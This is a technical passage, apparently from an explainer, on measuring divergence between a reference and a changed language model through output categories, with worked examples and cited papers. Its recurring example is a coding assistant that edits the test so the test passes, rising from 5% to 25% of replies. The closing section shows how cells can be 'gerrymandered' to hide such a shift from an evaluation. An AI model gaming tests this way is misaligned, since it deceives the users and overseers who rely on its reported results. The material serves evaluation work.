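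Moving each text to the cell whose tangent is highest at that text's ratio cannot lower the average height. The cells' overall ratios change, but a convex curve is never below its tangents, so the new divergence is at least as large as the new average, and therefore no smaller than the old divergence. Each of several straight lines is highest over at most one interval, so the new cells are intervals of the likelihood ratio.

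For the coding assistant, the best two-cell partition splits the outputs between the ratios 0.6 and 1. The upper cell contains every edit to the test, along with the terse correct and partial fixes. It has probability 88% under P and 45% under Q, so the partition's divergence is 0.408 nats, compared with 0.266 for the four outcomes. The best four-cell partition retains 0.620 nats, or 98% of the total, while the four outcomes retain 42%. One of its cells combines terse partial fixes, terse questions and chatty edits to the test, which is not a category an evaluator would choose or a user would care about.

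### How many more replies two cells require

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has changed may not need to preserve most of the divergence. Pensia, Jog and Loh ask in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2023) how many more samples it takes to tell P from Q when each sample is reduced to one of a few cells. They count the samples needed to bring the sum of the two error probabilities (naming P when the source is Q, and naming Q when it is P) down to 0.1.

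This number depends on the *Hellinger distance*, d, which they define by

> d² = Σ ( √P(y) − √Q(y) )²

The Hellinger distance d between two models' output distributions P and Q is zero when the distributions are identical, and d² is 2 when they have no text in common. The sum of √(P(y) Q(y)) over all texts y equals 1 − d²/2, and for n independent replies the corresponding sum is (1 − d²/2)ⁿ. The models become easy to tell apart once this value is small, so the number of replies required is 1/d² up to a constant factor.

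Cutting at a likelihood ratio of 1 seems the natural choice, because it preserves the total variation distance. This is *Scheffé's test*, and Pensia and colleagues show with three outcomes how badly it can do. For a small number ρ, the probabilities are:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | ρ | ½ − 2ρ | ½ + ρ |
| Q | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Outcomes 1 and 3 are more probable under P, so the test merges them into one outcome with probability ½ + 2ρ under P and ½ under the other distribution. Merging leaves the total variation distance at 2ρ but reduces d² from about ρ to about 4ρ².

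With ρ = 0.01, P produces outcome 1 in one reply out of a hundred, and Q never produces it. Seeing it once proves that the replies came from P, and 230 replies bring the error down to 0.1. Merging outcome 1 with a common outcome gives a combined rate of 52% under P and 50% under Q, a difference that takes about 6,800 replies to detect. D(P||Q) falls from infinity to 0.0008 nats. A partition that puts outcome 1 in a cell by itself would keep 98% of d².

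If distinguishing two distributions takes n samples of full text, Scheffé's two-cell test may take on the order of n². Pensia and colleagues prove that a better choice of two cells never takes more than a constant times n log n. With k cells, the log n factor falls to (log n)/k, or to a constant once k exceeds log n. The same partition can be used for every sample.

The proof for two cells splits the texts by whether their ratios are far from 1 or close to it. If ratios above 2 account for much of d², a cut at 2 keeps a constant share of it. If ratios between 1 and 2 account for much of d², a cut at 1 + δ keeps about δ² times the probability under Q that a text's ratio is at least 1 + δ. The best choice of δ loses at most a logarithmic factor. The argument for ratios below 1 follows by symmetry.

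This factor is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the texts form groups, each with half the squared deviation of the previous group but twice the probability. All the groups then contribute equally to d², and a single cut can recover only about one group's share. The number of groups can be as large as the logarithm of 1/d². These results describe how the requirement grows, but they are unsuitable for planning an evaluation because one of the explicit bounds has a constant of 1,800.

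Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, extend the result to unequal prior probabilities. For example, an auditor may think there is only a 1% chance that a provider has swapped its model, and want an error probability well below 1%. Earlier work allowed for a further increase in the number of replies when one hypothesis was improbable beforehand. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the factor (log n)/k still suffices, provided the target error is at most a sixteenth of the smaller prior probability, and that no better factor holds in general. They also show that redrawing the cells after each reply, based on the earlier outcomes, can reduce the number of replies by at most a factor of about four.

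Neither result carries over to the KL divergence in general. Kazemi and colleagues' theorem covers divergences whose function f grows at most linearly, and they note that this excludes KL. Suppose ten groups of texts have log ratios of 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 5,120 nats, and P's probability for them starts at 1% and halves each time. Each group contributes 0.1 nats, and the total KL divergence is about 0.98 nats. The best single cut keeps only 0.20 nats, and the share it keeps shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer. Yet a cut just below the first group preserves over 99% of d², so a two-cell partition can be nearly perfect for detecting a change while missing most of its KL divergence.

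### What likelihood-ratio cells require

Drawing these cells requires knowing both distributions, so an outside tester who sees only replies can't draw them. The next version of the model also needs new cells.

Using one small partition for many models can greatly increase the number of samples needed to tell them apart. Without grouping, the number needed to identify which of M distributions produced the samples grows only with the logarithm of M. Pensia and colleagues show that with a fixed number of cells, it can grow in proportion to M, even if the evaluator adapts the cells along the way.

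A partition tuned to the two models can also be sensitive to errors in their assumed distributions. In the three-outcome example, suppose the tester believes the reference model never produces outcome 1, but it actually does so in 1% of its replies. The cell for outcome 1 then has the same probability under both models and can't help tell them apart. Scheffé's test would still have a difference to detect, 52% against 50.5%. Pensia and colleagues find more generally that Scheffé's test tolerates errors in the assumed distributions up to about the size of the total variation distance, while their better cut is only guaranteed to tolerate errors up to about the square of that distance.

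If the distributions are unknown, an evaluator can try to learn good cells from samples. *Quantization via Empirical Divergence Maximization* (Lexa, 2011) studies rules that choose cells to maximize the KL divergence estimated from n training samples. Under a favorable condition on the distributions, the method's error can shrink as fast as 1/n.

Even well-learned cells only help an evaluator detect that a model has changed. To judge whether the change is good or bad, the evaluator still has to define outcomes for that purpose.

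### Fine partitions and small samples

Refining the partition never lowers the divergence between two models, but it can make the divergence harder to estimate. Evaluators estimate the cell probabilities from a limited number of replies, and with more cells, random differences between the two samples are easier to mistake for differences between the models.

Suppose P and Q are identical, and an evaluator draws n replies from each and sorts them into k cells. Let p̂ and q̂ be the observed frequencies of a cell and q its true probability. When every cell has a reasonable number of replies, the KL divergence between the observed frequencies is approximately

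> ½ Σ over cells of (p̂ − q̂)² / q

The difference p̂ − q̂ has mean zero and variance 2q(1 − q)/n. The sum therefore averages Σ (1 − q)/n = (k − 1)/n. With 500 cells and 5,000 replies from each model, this is about 0.1 nats, even though the true divergence is zero.

Repeating the experiment doesn't expose the error. The standard deviation of the estimate is √(2(k − 1))/n, or 0.006 nats here, so the evaluator would find a divergence close to 0.1 every time.

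Divergences estimated from samples can appear to break the data-processing inequality. If a developer computes a token-level divergence of 0.02 nats from log-probabilities, and an evaluator using 500 categories reports 0.12, the likely explanation is sampling noise. The inequality holds for the observed frequencies, so merging categories never raises the estimate, but an estimate from a sample can still exceed the true token-level divergence.

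When the models differ, the bias is about (k − 2 + Σ P(c)/Q(c))/(2n). It is larger if P favors outcomes that are rare under Q, because the evaluator has few replies for estimating their probabilities under Q. For the coding assistant's four outcomes, the ratios add up to 7, so with 100 replies from each model, the estimate would on average be roughly 0.045 nats above the true divergence of 0.266. An evaluator can measure the noise by drawing two batches from the reference model, with the same partition and sample size, and computing the divergence between them.

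*Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla et al., 2021) analyzes the tradeoff between two errors. Coarse cells make the models look closer than they are, and small samples make them look further apart, partly because each sample misses some of the cells. The paper studies the *frontier integral*, which averages KL divergences from P and Q to mixtures of the two. A mixture gives positive probability to everything that either model can produce, so the integral is always finite, and it lies between 0 and 1.

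The bound on the total error, with k cells and n replies, has a sampling part that grows roughly with √(k/n) and a grouping part that shrinks as 1/k if the cells are well-chosen intervals of the likelihood ratio. Balancing the two parts makes k proportional to the cube root of n. Ignoring constants, that means about 17 cells for 5,000 replies, and 500 cells would need 125 million replies. More cells can be used if a few of them hold most of the probability, since the rare cells then add little to the error. These figures are for the frontier integral and are only a rough guide for the KL divergence.

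### Empty cells and smoothing

If a cell contains replies from P but none from Q, the estimated D(P||Q) is infinite. With 20 replies from each version of the coding assistant, there is a 36% chance that none of Q's replies edits the test. More replies make this less likely but never impossible, so the exact average of the plain estimate is infinite, and (k − 1)/n describes its typical size. No estimator fully solves this problem. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that every estimator of the KL divergence over k cells has an infinite worst-case average squared error. This is because Q might give a cell a probability too small for a sample of the given size to reveal, and the divergence depends on how small it is.

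*Smoothing* adds a constant b to the count in every cell before computing frequencies. It makes every estimate finite, but the result can depend heavily on b. Suppose that P edits the test in 5 of 20 replies and Q in none. This cell contributes 0.98 nats to the estimate with b = 0.1, 0.60 with b = 0.5 (a common choice named after Krichevsky and Trofimov), and 0.45 with b = 1. The true contribution is 0.40. An evaluator in this position should report the counts, which show that Q's rate could be anywhere from zero to about 14%.

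Smoothing also does little to reduce the upward bias. With two identical models and 500 equally likely cells, adding 0.5 to each count lowers the spurious divergence only from about 0.10 to about 0.09 nats.

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) derives error bounds for smoothed estimates of bounded f-divergences such as the frontier integral. With k cells, guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes roughly k/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 500 cells and an error of 0.1, this is 50,000 replies.

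### Choosing cells on separate data

All of these calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the partition before looking at the replies. Choosing it afterwards can create a much larger false difference. In the earlier example, two identical models each gave 5,000 replies across 500 equally likely cells. An evaluator could merge the cells that received more replies from P into one outcome and those that received more from Q into another, assigning each tied cell at random. By chance alone, P's frequency for the first outcome would then be about 59% and Q's about 41%. The estimated divergence would be 0.064 nats, compared with an average of 0.0002 nats for two outcomes fixed in advance.

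Splitting the sample keeps the search for a partition from inflating the estimated divergence. The evaluator chooses the cells using one half of the replies and estimates their probabilities using only the other half. Because the partition doesn't depend on the second half, it can be treated as a fixed outcome map there, and the data-processing inequality applies to its true divergence. If the first half leads to a poor choice of cells, the estimate will be lower than it could have been.

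The same precaution applies whenever someone uses the data to define the outcomes, for instance by grouping replies with a clustering program or by adding a category to the grading rules after noticing an odd reply from the changed model. Such a category may well be the most informative one in the evaluation, but its frequency has to be measured on replies that weren't used to define it.

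## What measurements on language models show

Researchers who measure real models rarely know the likelihood ratios needed to choose the best cells, so they sort replies by something easier to compute, such as the final answer, position in an embedding space, or a second model's judgment that two texts mean the same thing. All of these methods can put a text in the wrong cell, and some do not produce a partition.

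### Matching final answers

For mathematics and other tasks with a checkable answer, the outcome map is usually a short program. It searches the reply for an answer in an agreed format, compares it with the reference answer and returns "right" or "wrong". The program applies the same rule to every text, so it is a true outcome map, but the results can depend heavily on which answer it extracts.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning to train three small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and scored the last answer in each reply. Before training, the models answered the question and then kept inventing and answering new ones until they reached the length limit. Qwen2.5-1.5B's last answer was correct in 20% of cases. In another 41%, its first answer was correct but it carried on. After training, its accuracy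 was 79%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that about two-thirds of the gain came from learning to stop.

Under the last-answer rule, the rise from 20% to 79% is an outcome-level divergence of 0.80 nats. If a correct first answer also counts, the reference model starts at about 61%. Assuming the trained model always stops after one answer, it stays at 79%, and the divergence is 0.07 nats. Both figures are valid lower bounds on the change in the model's texts, because learning to stop is a real change, but 0.80 nats greatly overstates the improvement in mathematics.

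Answer matching also ignores everything before the answer, so a lucky guess, a careful derivation and incoherent text count as the same outcome if they end with the same number.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Many questions have answers that can be phrased in several ways, and exact matching would put each phrasing in a separate cell. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) instead groups sampled answers by meaning to measure how uncertain a model is. Its measure, *semantic entropy*, is the entropy of the cell probabilities, −Σ P(c) ln P(c). If a model answers "Paris" with probability .5, "It's Paris" with .4 and "London" with .1, the entropy is 0.94 nats over texts but only 0.33 over meanings. Semantic entropy describes a single model, but an evaluator could use the same cells to compute a divergence between two models.

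Two answers go into the same cell if each *entails* the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other. A small classifier tests for entailment in both directions. Its input includes the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found the classifier 92.7% accurate on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so at an error rate of 7.3% the classifier would misclassify about three pairs.

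Judgments about pairs also need not define a partition. A partition requires that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Strict logical entailment has this property (*transitivity*), but a classifier's judgments may not. Suppose three answers give a town's population as 100,000, 108,000 and 116,000, and the classifier treats any two figures within 10% of each other as equivalent. It will match the lowest figure with the middle one and the middle one with the highest, but not the lowest with the highest.

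Kuhn and colleagues' program assumes transitivity and, to save time, compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cell. The cells can therefore depend on the order of the answers. If 100,000 comes first, 108,000 joins it and 116,000 gets its own cell. If 116,000 comes first, 108,000 joins that instead, and 100,000 gets its own cell. If 108,000 comes first, all three end up together.

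This can make identical models appear to differ. Suppose both give the three figures with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and an evaluator sorts each model's replies separately. If one batch starts with the lowest figure and the other with the highest, the cell with the lower figures has probability 0.6 for one model and 0.4 for the other. Because the evaluator has unknowingly used a different outcome map for each model, the measured divergence is 0.08 nats, although the true divergence is zero.

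A fixed list of reference answers solves this problem without a better classifier. The evaluator assigns each reply to the first answer on the list that it matches, and puts replies that match none in a separate cell. If the classifier always returns the same result for the same pair, every reply has exactly one outcome and the data-processing inequality applies, though the classifier's mistakes still affect what the cells mean.

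Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, acknowledge that a text might fit more than one meaning, but they too assign each text to only one. They also correct Kuhn and colleagues' estimate of semantic entropy, which averages −ln P(c) with equal weight on every cell and gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33 for the Paris example. Aichberger and colleagues instead weight each cell by its probability, estimated from the sampled texts.

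Small samples can miss a meaning. Kuhn and colleagues find that fewer than 20 answers often suffice to estimate uncertainty, but a meaning with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten answers. Aichberger and colleagues therefore search for alternative meanings. Their program finds the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning, swaps in plausible alternatives and has the model continue from there. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", it is more likely to replace "Einstein" than "proposed". It then weights each new answer by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the search, so that the search does not inflate the estimated probabilities of rare meanings.

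### Clusters of embeddings

Entailment works for short answers, but two whole articles rarely entail each other. For longer texts, evaluators often use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text and that tend to be similar for similar texts. A clustering program such as k-means chooses a set of centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. Once the centres are fixed, every possible text belongs to exactly one cluster, so the clusters form a true partition. However, the boundaries depend on what the embedding represents. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign may well be in the same cluster, and two nearly identical texts can be in different ones.

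MAUVE, a well-known score for comparing a model's writing with human writing, works this way. Its inventors credited its good agreement with human judges to the divergence it uses, which combines KL divergences from the two distributions to mixtures of them. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-2, each with plain sampling and with top-p sampling. These eight systems are now mainly of historical interest.

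Each system completed human-written web texts from their first ten words, producing 5,000 texts to compare with 5,000 human ones. Pimentel and colleagues used the largest GPT-2 to embed the last word of every text, then used k-means to sort the human texts and the system's texts together into 500 clusters. They smoothed the cluster counts by adding one to each. They also estimated divergences between the texts themselves. To do this, they fitted simple models that predict each word from the previous four to the human texts and to each system's output.

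Because the divergence between texts decomposes into outcomes and wording, the true divergence between clusters is a lower bound on it. Pimentel and colleagues argue that it is also a poor estimate. They compared the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to its texts with those implied by simple word models and by cluster frequencies. The word models ranked the texts much as GPT-2 did, but the cluster frequencies correlated negatively with GPT-2's probabilities.

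This is only indirect evidence, because the tightness of the bound depends on the likelihood ratios between two distributions and not on either one's probabilities. The limited number of clusters is a more direct reason for doubt. For 500 clusters that are equally likely under the reference, the cap is ln 500, or 6.2 nats, which a difference of 0.1 nats per token exceeds within 63 tokens. (Sampling noise pushes the other way, since two identical distributions would still seem to differ by about 0.08 nats at this sample size.)

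Pimentel and colleagues tested five divergences, including the KL divergence in both directions and MAUVE's own. All five correlated more strongly with human ratings of eight systems when computed over clusters than over texts. The KL divergence of the system from human text, computed over clusters, did slightly better than MAUVE's own divergence. MAUVE's success therefore seems to come mostly from its clusters. However, eight systems are few for a correlation, and all were versions of one English-language model.

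To find out which changes to a text affect the clusters, Pimentel and colleagues split the human texts into two halves of 2,500, altered one half and measured its divergence from the other. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. Human text without articles was closer to normal human text than GPT-2's output was, by all the cluster divergences. Cutting texts to a third of their length had a larger effect, as did replacing the first half of each text with the first half of another, which leaves the sentences intact but makes the text as a whole incoherent. Shuffling all the words, or removing common function words such as "that" and "so", made the altered texts look completely different from the unaltered ones.

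These clusters don't capture missing articles, a defect that readers would notice at once and consider serious. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may do little harm, or even help, when all the systems being compared already write grammatically. They also warn that developers could exploit it to raise their scores. The information in the clusters also depends on the texts used to form them. Clusters formed from general web text predicted whether a review was positive or negative, but clusters predicted the author or topic well only when they were formed from texts that varied in those respects.

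The agreement with human ratings shows that these cells were useful for ranking writing quality, but not that they captured most of the difference between the texts. A measure can match people's preferences better because it discards differences they don't care about.

### Few changed tokens, many changed answers

*Sparse but Critical*, a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines the question at the level of individual tokens. It studies *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The reference model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the two main changed models were trained with different recipes. SimpleRL keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, while DAPO has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens.

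The changed models wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition. The team compared the next-token distributions of the changed model and the reference model at every position in these solutions, after top-p truncation. They used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint of the two and always lies between 0 and ln 2.

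This divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Fine-tuning on example solutions changed a much larger share of positions, so training does not always produce such sparse changes. On average, the changes were largest near the beginning of a solution, with a smaller rise at the end. Even where the distributions clearly differed, the changed model's most probable token was among the reference model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL.

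The team then tested how much these few positions matter. They had the reference model write a solution but let the changed model choose the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They also did the reverse, inserting the reference model's choices into the changed model's solutions. The table gives the results for AIME 2024. The counts leave out insertions that matched the token already chosen.

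| Main writer | Source of inserted tokens | Tokens inserted per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy without insertions | Accuracy with insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reference model | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Reference model | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Reference model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

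On the 2025 competition, inserting 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the reference model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of insertions, and no single token was decisive.

The mixture recovers the changed model's accuracy with surprisingly few insertions. Recovery at a low threshold is itself expected from the design, because with a threshold of zero the changed model would choose the token wherever the two models differed at all, and the mixture would be identical to the changed model.

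Many of the inserted tokens looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but they changed how the solution continued. Two unfinished solutions can mean the same thing so far but have different chances of reaching the right answer. Grouping unfinished texts by meaning would hide that difference.

### Why sparse changes can add up

If we count only right and wrong answers, the change from 8.2% to 25.5% correct for SimpleRL is an outcome-level divergence of 0.13 nats, and the change to 44.8% for DAPO is 0.48 nats. These figures pool all the problems, so the average divergence per problem could be much higher. For example, if the reference model solved every problem 8.2% of the time, while SimpleRL always solved 25.5% of the problems and never solved the rest, the average would be about 0.70 nats.

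Sparse changes can still produce a large token-level divergence, because the total depends on how many positions change and by how much. The insertion counts suggest that SimpleRL solutions are about 1,000 tokens long, so 2% would be 20 positions. If the next-token KL divergence averaged 0.5 nats at those positions, they would contribute 10 nats, or 75 times the right-or-wrong figure. For DAPO, the counts suggest about 3,600 tokens, so 17% would be roughly 600 positions, which would contribute 60 nats at an average of 0.1 nats each.

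At only 0.001 nats each, the other 980 positions in a SimpleRL solution would add about 1 nat, still far more than 0.13.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence also compresses the largest changes. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the changed model gives one of them a probability of .9. If the reference model gives that token .01, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.50 nats and the KL divergence is 3.8. If the reference model gives it .001, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.52, while the KL divergence rises to 5.9. If truncation removes the token from the reference model's distribution, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.53 and the KL divergence is infinite.

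The Qwen team chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it stays finite on truncated distributions. But a few extreme positions can dominate a KL divergence while barely affecting the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At about 5% of the positions where DAPO clearly changed the distribution, the changed model's most likely token had a probability below .01 under the reference model. This almost never happened with SimpleRL.

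Truncation can also make a difference disappear. If a token has probability .96 under the reference model and .999 under the changed model, top-p sampling with a threshold of .95 removes every other token from both, leaving identical distributions. The KL divergence at that position is therefore zero when the models run with this truncation. Under plain sampling it is at least 0.036 nats, and a thousand such positions would add at least 36 nats. The team reports that the changes remained sparse with other thresholds and with estimates of the full distributions. This supports the claim about sparsity but does not establish that the total divergence is small.

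### Language drift in reasoning text

Models trained with RLVR usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward often depends only on the answer. In that case, two pieces of reasoning that lead to the same answer get the same reward, so the wording can change without lowering it. Researchers call it *language drift* when the reasoning text becomes idiosyncratic, ungrammatical or unreadable.

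Sullivan and Koller define drift as the KL divergence D(human||model), averaged over prompts, where "human" is a hypothetical distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write. They prove that training on answers alone can keep raising the expected reward while drift grows without limit. Under supervised training, drift has a finite limit because the model has to fit a fixed set of example texts that include reasoning.

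A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the reasoning for a correct answer can be worded in only two ways, and people use each half the time. If training lowers the probability of one wording to one in a million, drift is 6.2 nats. At one in a billion it is 9.7 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability falls further, although every answer is still correct. The divergence in the other direction, D(model||human), which RLHF penalties use, never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model can therefore have high drift in this sense because it has stopped writing some of the things people write, even if it writes nothing that people would not.

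The direction of the divergence matters even more for another of their theorems, that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this as evidence that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without sacrificing performance. But the theorem holds because the best possible model never gives a wrong answer, and people sometimes do. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a developer samples human solutions until one is correct. The resulting system is always right, and people wrote all of its reasoning. Its drift is infinite by their definition, but the divergence in the other direction is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats.

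Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people cannot solve, a model that reasons as people do and still gets the right answer must be using the words differently. Their reply is fair for problems beyond human ability, but it does not apply when correct human reasoning exists and the model only has to produce it more often. They also acknowledge that the theorem does not quantify the drift a given improvement requires in practice.

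Some evidence for a practical tradeoff comes from other cited work. DeepSeek found that penalizing its model for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but the answers less accurate. Another researcher removed the illegible parts of models' reasoning and found that performance dropped considerably. The strange wording may therefore help produce the answers, in which case it cannot vary independently of them.

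In their own experiments, Sullivan and Koller measured readability instead of KL divergence, because nobody can compute the human distribution. They trained the Qwen model, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 1B both with DAPO and with supervised training on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each. Three small instruction-following models then read increasingly long portions of the reasoning, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer the writer would submit. A higher success rate means the reasoning was easier to follow.

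For Llama and Gemma, the readers followed the reasoning less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The area between the two curves was 0.24 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma. Qwen showed almost no difference. When the readers were models trained the same way as the writer but with different seeds, Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was again harder to follow after reinforcement learning, which suggests that each training run had drifted in its own direction.

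According to Sullivan and Koller, Qwen differed because it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn new behavior. This is plausible, but with only three models there could be other explanations.

Accuracy also rose during training in these experiments, from 2% to 23% for Llama and from 1% to 12% for Gemma, so they do not show wording changing while answers stay the same. A more relevant comparison matched each reinforcement-learning model with a supervised checkpoint of similar accuracy, and differences in readability of 0.28 and 0.18 remained. Two models can therefore have nearly the same accuracy and still reason in noticeably different ways. The test cannot measure this difference in nats. The difference in scores may also reflect something other than unreadable language, since a model that leaves the decisive calculation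 until the end would score worse even if it wrote perfect English.

### Penalties based on the similarity of tokens

A KL penalty applies to harmless changes of wording as well as to changes in what the model does. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) proposes a penalty that is smaller when the new token is similar to the old one. If the reference model would describe a picture with the word "cat", a model that prefers "kitten" should count as closer to it than one that prefers "table". The KL divergence ignores this similarity because it compares the two models' probabilities for each token separately.

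Their penalty uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability must move between tokens, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each move counts as the amount of probability times the distance between the two tokens' embeddings, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. An exact calculation over a whole vocabulary would be too slow, so Na and colleagues use an approximation that keeps each model's 128 most probable tokens and the sampled token, and merges all the others into one dummy token. Each training step takes only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty, but the merging partitions the vocabulary, so moving probability among the merged tokens adds nothing to the penalty.

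Na and colleagues judged the results mainly by asking GPT-4 which of two replies was better. With the small model Gemma-2B, the Wasserstein version had a win rate of 61% against the KL version on summaries and 62% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate on summaries was only 53%. A related model trained to write code solved 8.8% of programming problems, against 8.3% for the KL version. These results show modest improvements in the quality of replies, but they don't show whether the new penalty is better at preventing unwanted changes in outcomes. In training, the two penalties had a correlation of 0.917, so they mostly rose and fell together.

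In theory, the new penalty lacks the upper bound that a KL limit places on changes in outcomes. The chain rule over tokens does not hold for Wasserstein distances, and even for a single token they limit a change in outcomes only if tokens that lead to different outcomes are far apart.

Suppose a model must write "approve" or "reject", and the distance between these words is 0.1 because they occur in similar contexts. The reference model approves 95% of applications. A changed model that approves only 45% has moved half of its probability a distance of 0.1, and the probability moved times the distance is 0.05. Moving 5% of the probability to an unrelated word at distance 1 would give the same value. The KL divergence for the change in approvals is 0.98 nats, so a tight KL limit would have prevented this change.

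The insertion experiments in *Sparse but Critical* suggest that this problem extends beyond opposites, since tokens that seemed interchangeable to a reader could change whether a solution was correct. But for long replies, losing the KL guarantee may matter little in practice, because a limit of tens of nats on the whole reply already allows almost any change in the probability of a common outcome.

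## Whether a partition can hide a shift that matters

A developer who reports only how often the coding assistant writes a correct fix will report 50% for both models. This partition has two cells, correct fixes and everything else, and the outcome-level divergence between the models is zero. The partition hides a rise in edits to the test from 5% to 25%, because partial fixes and questions, which are in the same cell as the edits, each fell by 10 points.

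There are seven ways to divide the four outcomes into two groups, and each amounts to a yes-or-no question about the reply:

| Question | Yes under Q | Yes under P | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a correct fix? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Is it a correct fix or a question? | 65% | 55% | 0.021 |
| Is it a partial fix? | 30% | 20% | 0.026 |
| Is it a correct or partial fix? | 80% | 70% | 0.028 |
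| Is it a question? | 15% | 5% | 0.051 |
| Does the test pass? | 55% | 75% | 0.086 |
| Does it edit the test? | 5% | 25% | 0.225 |

The test passes after a correct fix or an edit to the test, and fails otherwise. The partition "Does the test pass?" has the second-highest divergence, but the rise in the pass rate looks like an improvement even though it comes entirely from edits to the test. Keeping the four outcomes separate gives a divergence of 0.266 nats.

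When the divergence is zero, both models produce "correct fix" and "anything else" with the same probabilities, so no statistical test on those two counts can distinguish the models, however many replies are collected.

A partition may hide the shift even if one of its categories is named after the problem. Suppose the evaluator counts correct fixes, chatty edits to the test (perhaps under the heading "edits the test and explains why") and everything else. These have probabilities .50, .025 and .475 under both models, because only terse edits became more common. The divergence is again zero, and the report's line about edits to the test shows no change.

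In a *gerrymandered partition*, someone has drawn the cells so that increases and decreases in probability cancel inside them. The name comes from the practice of drawing voting districts to favor one party.

### Drawing cells that balance

A partition with a single cell always gives a divergence of zero, so it is obviously uninformative. But if no single text is very probable, you can also choose ten or a hundred cells of similar size that give a divergence of zero or very close to it.

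In the ideal case, P and Q are *atomless*, meaning that any set of texts with positive probability has a subset with a smaller positive probability. Each single text then has probability zero, like a single point on a dartboard. Every set S of texts gives a point (P(S), Q(S)) in the plane. By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges* (Dai and Feinberg, 2011) generalizes, these points form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The empty set gives (0, 0) and the set of all texts gives (1, 1), so the region contains (t, t) for every t between 0 and 1. For each such t, some set of texts therefore has probability exactly t under both models.

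Setting t = 1/10 in the theorem gives a set of texts that can serve as the first cell. Applying the theorem repeatedly to the remaining texts gives nine more cells, so that each of the ten has probability 10% under both models. Every f-divergence between the two models' outcome distributions is then zero, however large the token-level divergence is.

The case of two models also has a direct proof. We lay the texts around a circle of circumference 1, giving each set of texts a length equal to the average of its probabilities under P and Q. Then we slide an arc of length t around the circle. At every position, the arc's probabilities under P and Q add up to 2t. Each text is inside the arc for the same share of positions, so the difference between the two probabilities averages out to zero. The difference changes continuously, so it is zero at some position, where both probabilities equal t.

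There are only finitely many texts of limited length, so individual texts have positive probabilities and exact balance may be impossible. Dai and Feinberg give an example with three points of probability .10, .55 and .35, where a set of these points can have only eight different probabilities.

Near balance is still easy to achieve if no text is very probable. Let δ be the largest difference between P(y) and Q(y) for any text y. We list the texts one at a time, keeping a running total of P(y) − Q(y). If the total is zero or negative, we add a text that is at least as probable under P as under Q. If it is positive, we add one that is less probable under P. A suitable text is always left, because the differences over all texts add up to zero, and the running total stays within δ of zero. We then cut the list into k blocks of roughly equal probability under Q. Each block's probabilities under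 P and Q differ by at most 2δ, because this difference is the change in the running total across the block.

Since ln r ≤ r − 1, the KL divergence is at most the chi-squared divergence, which for these blocks is at most about 4k²δ². With k = 10 blocks and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

A very common text limits what such a partition can look like. Suppose Q answers 90% of requests with the same stock refusal, and P answers 30% with it. Any balanced cell that contains the refusal must have a probability of at least 90% under both models, which leaves at most 10% for all the other cells. A partition that hides a shift is therefore coarser for short, repetitive replies than for long ones.

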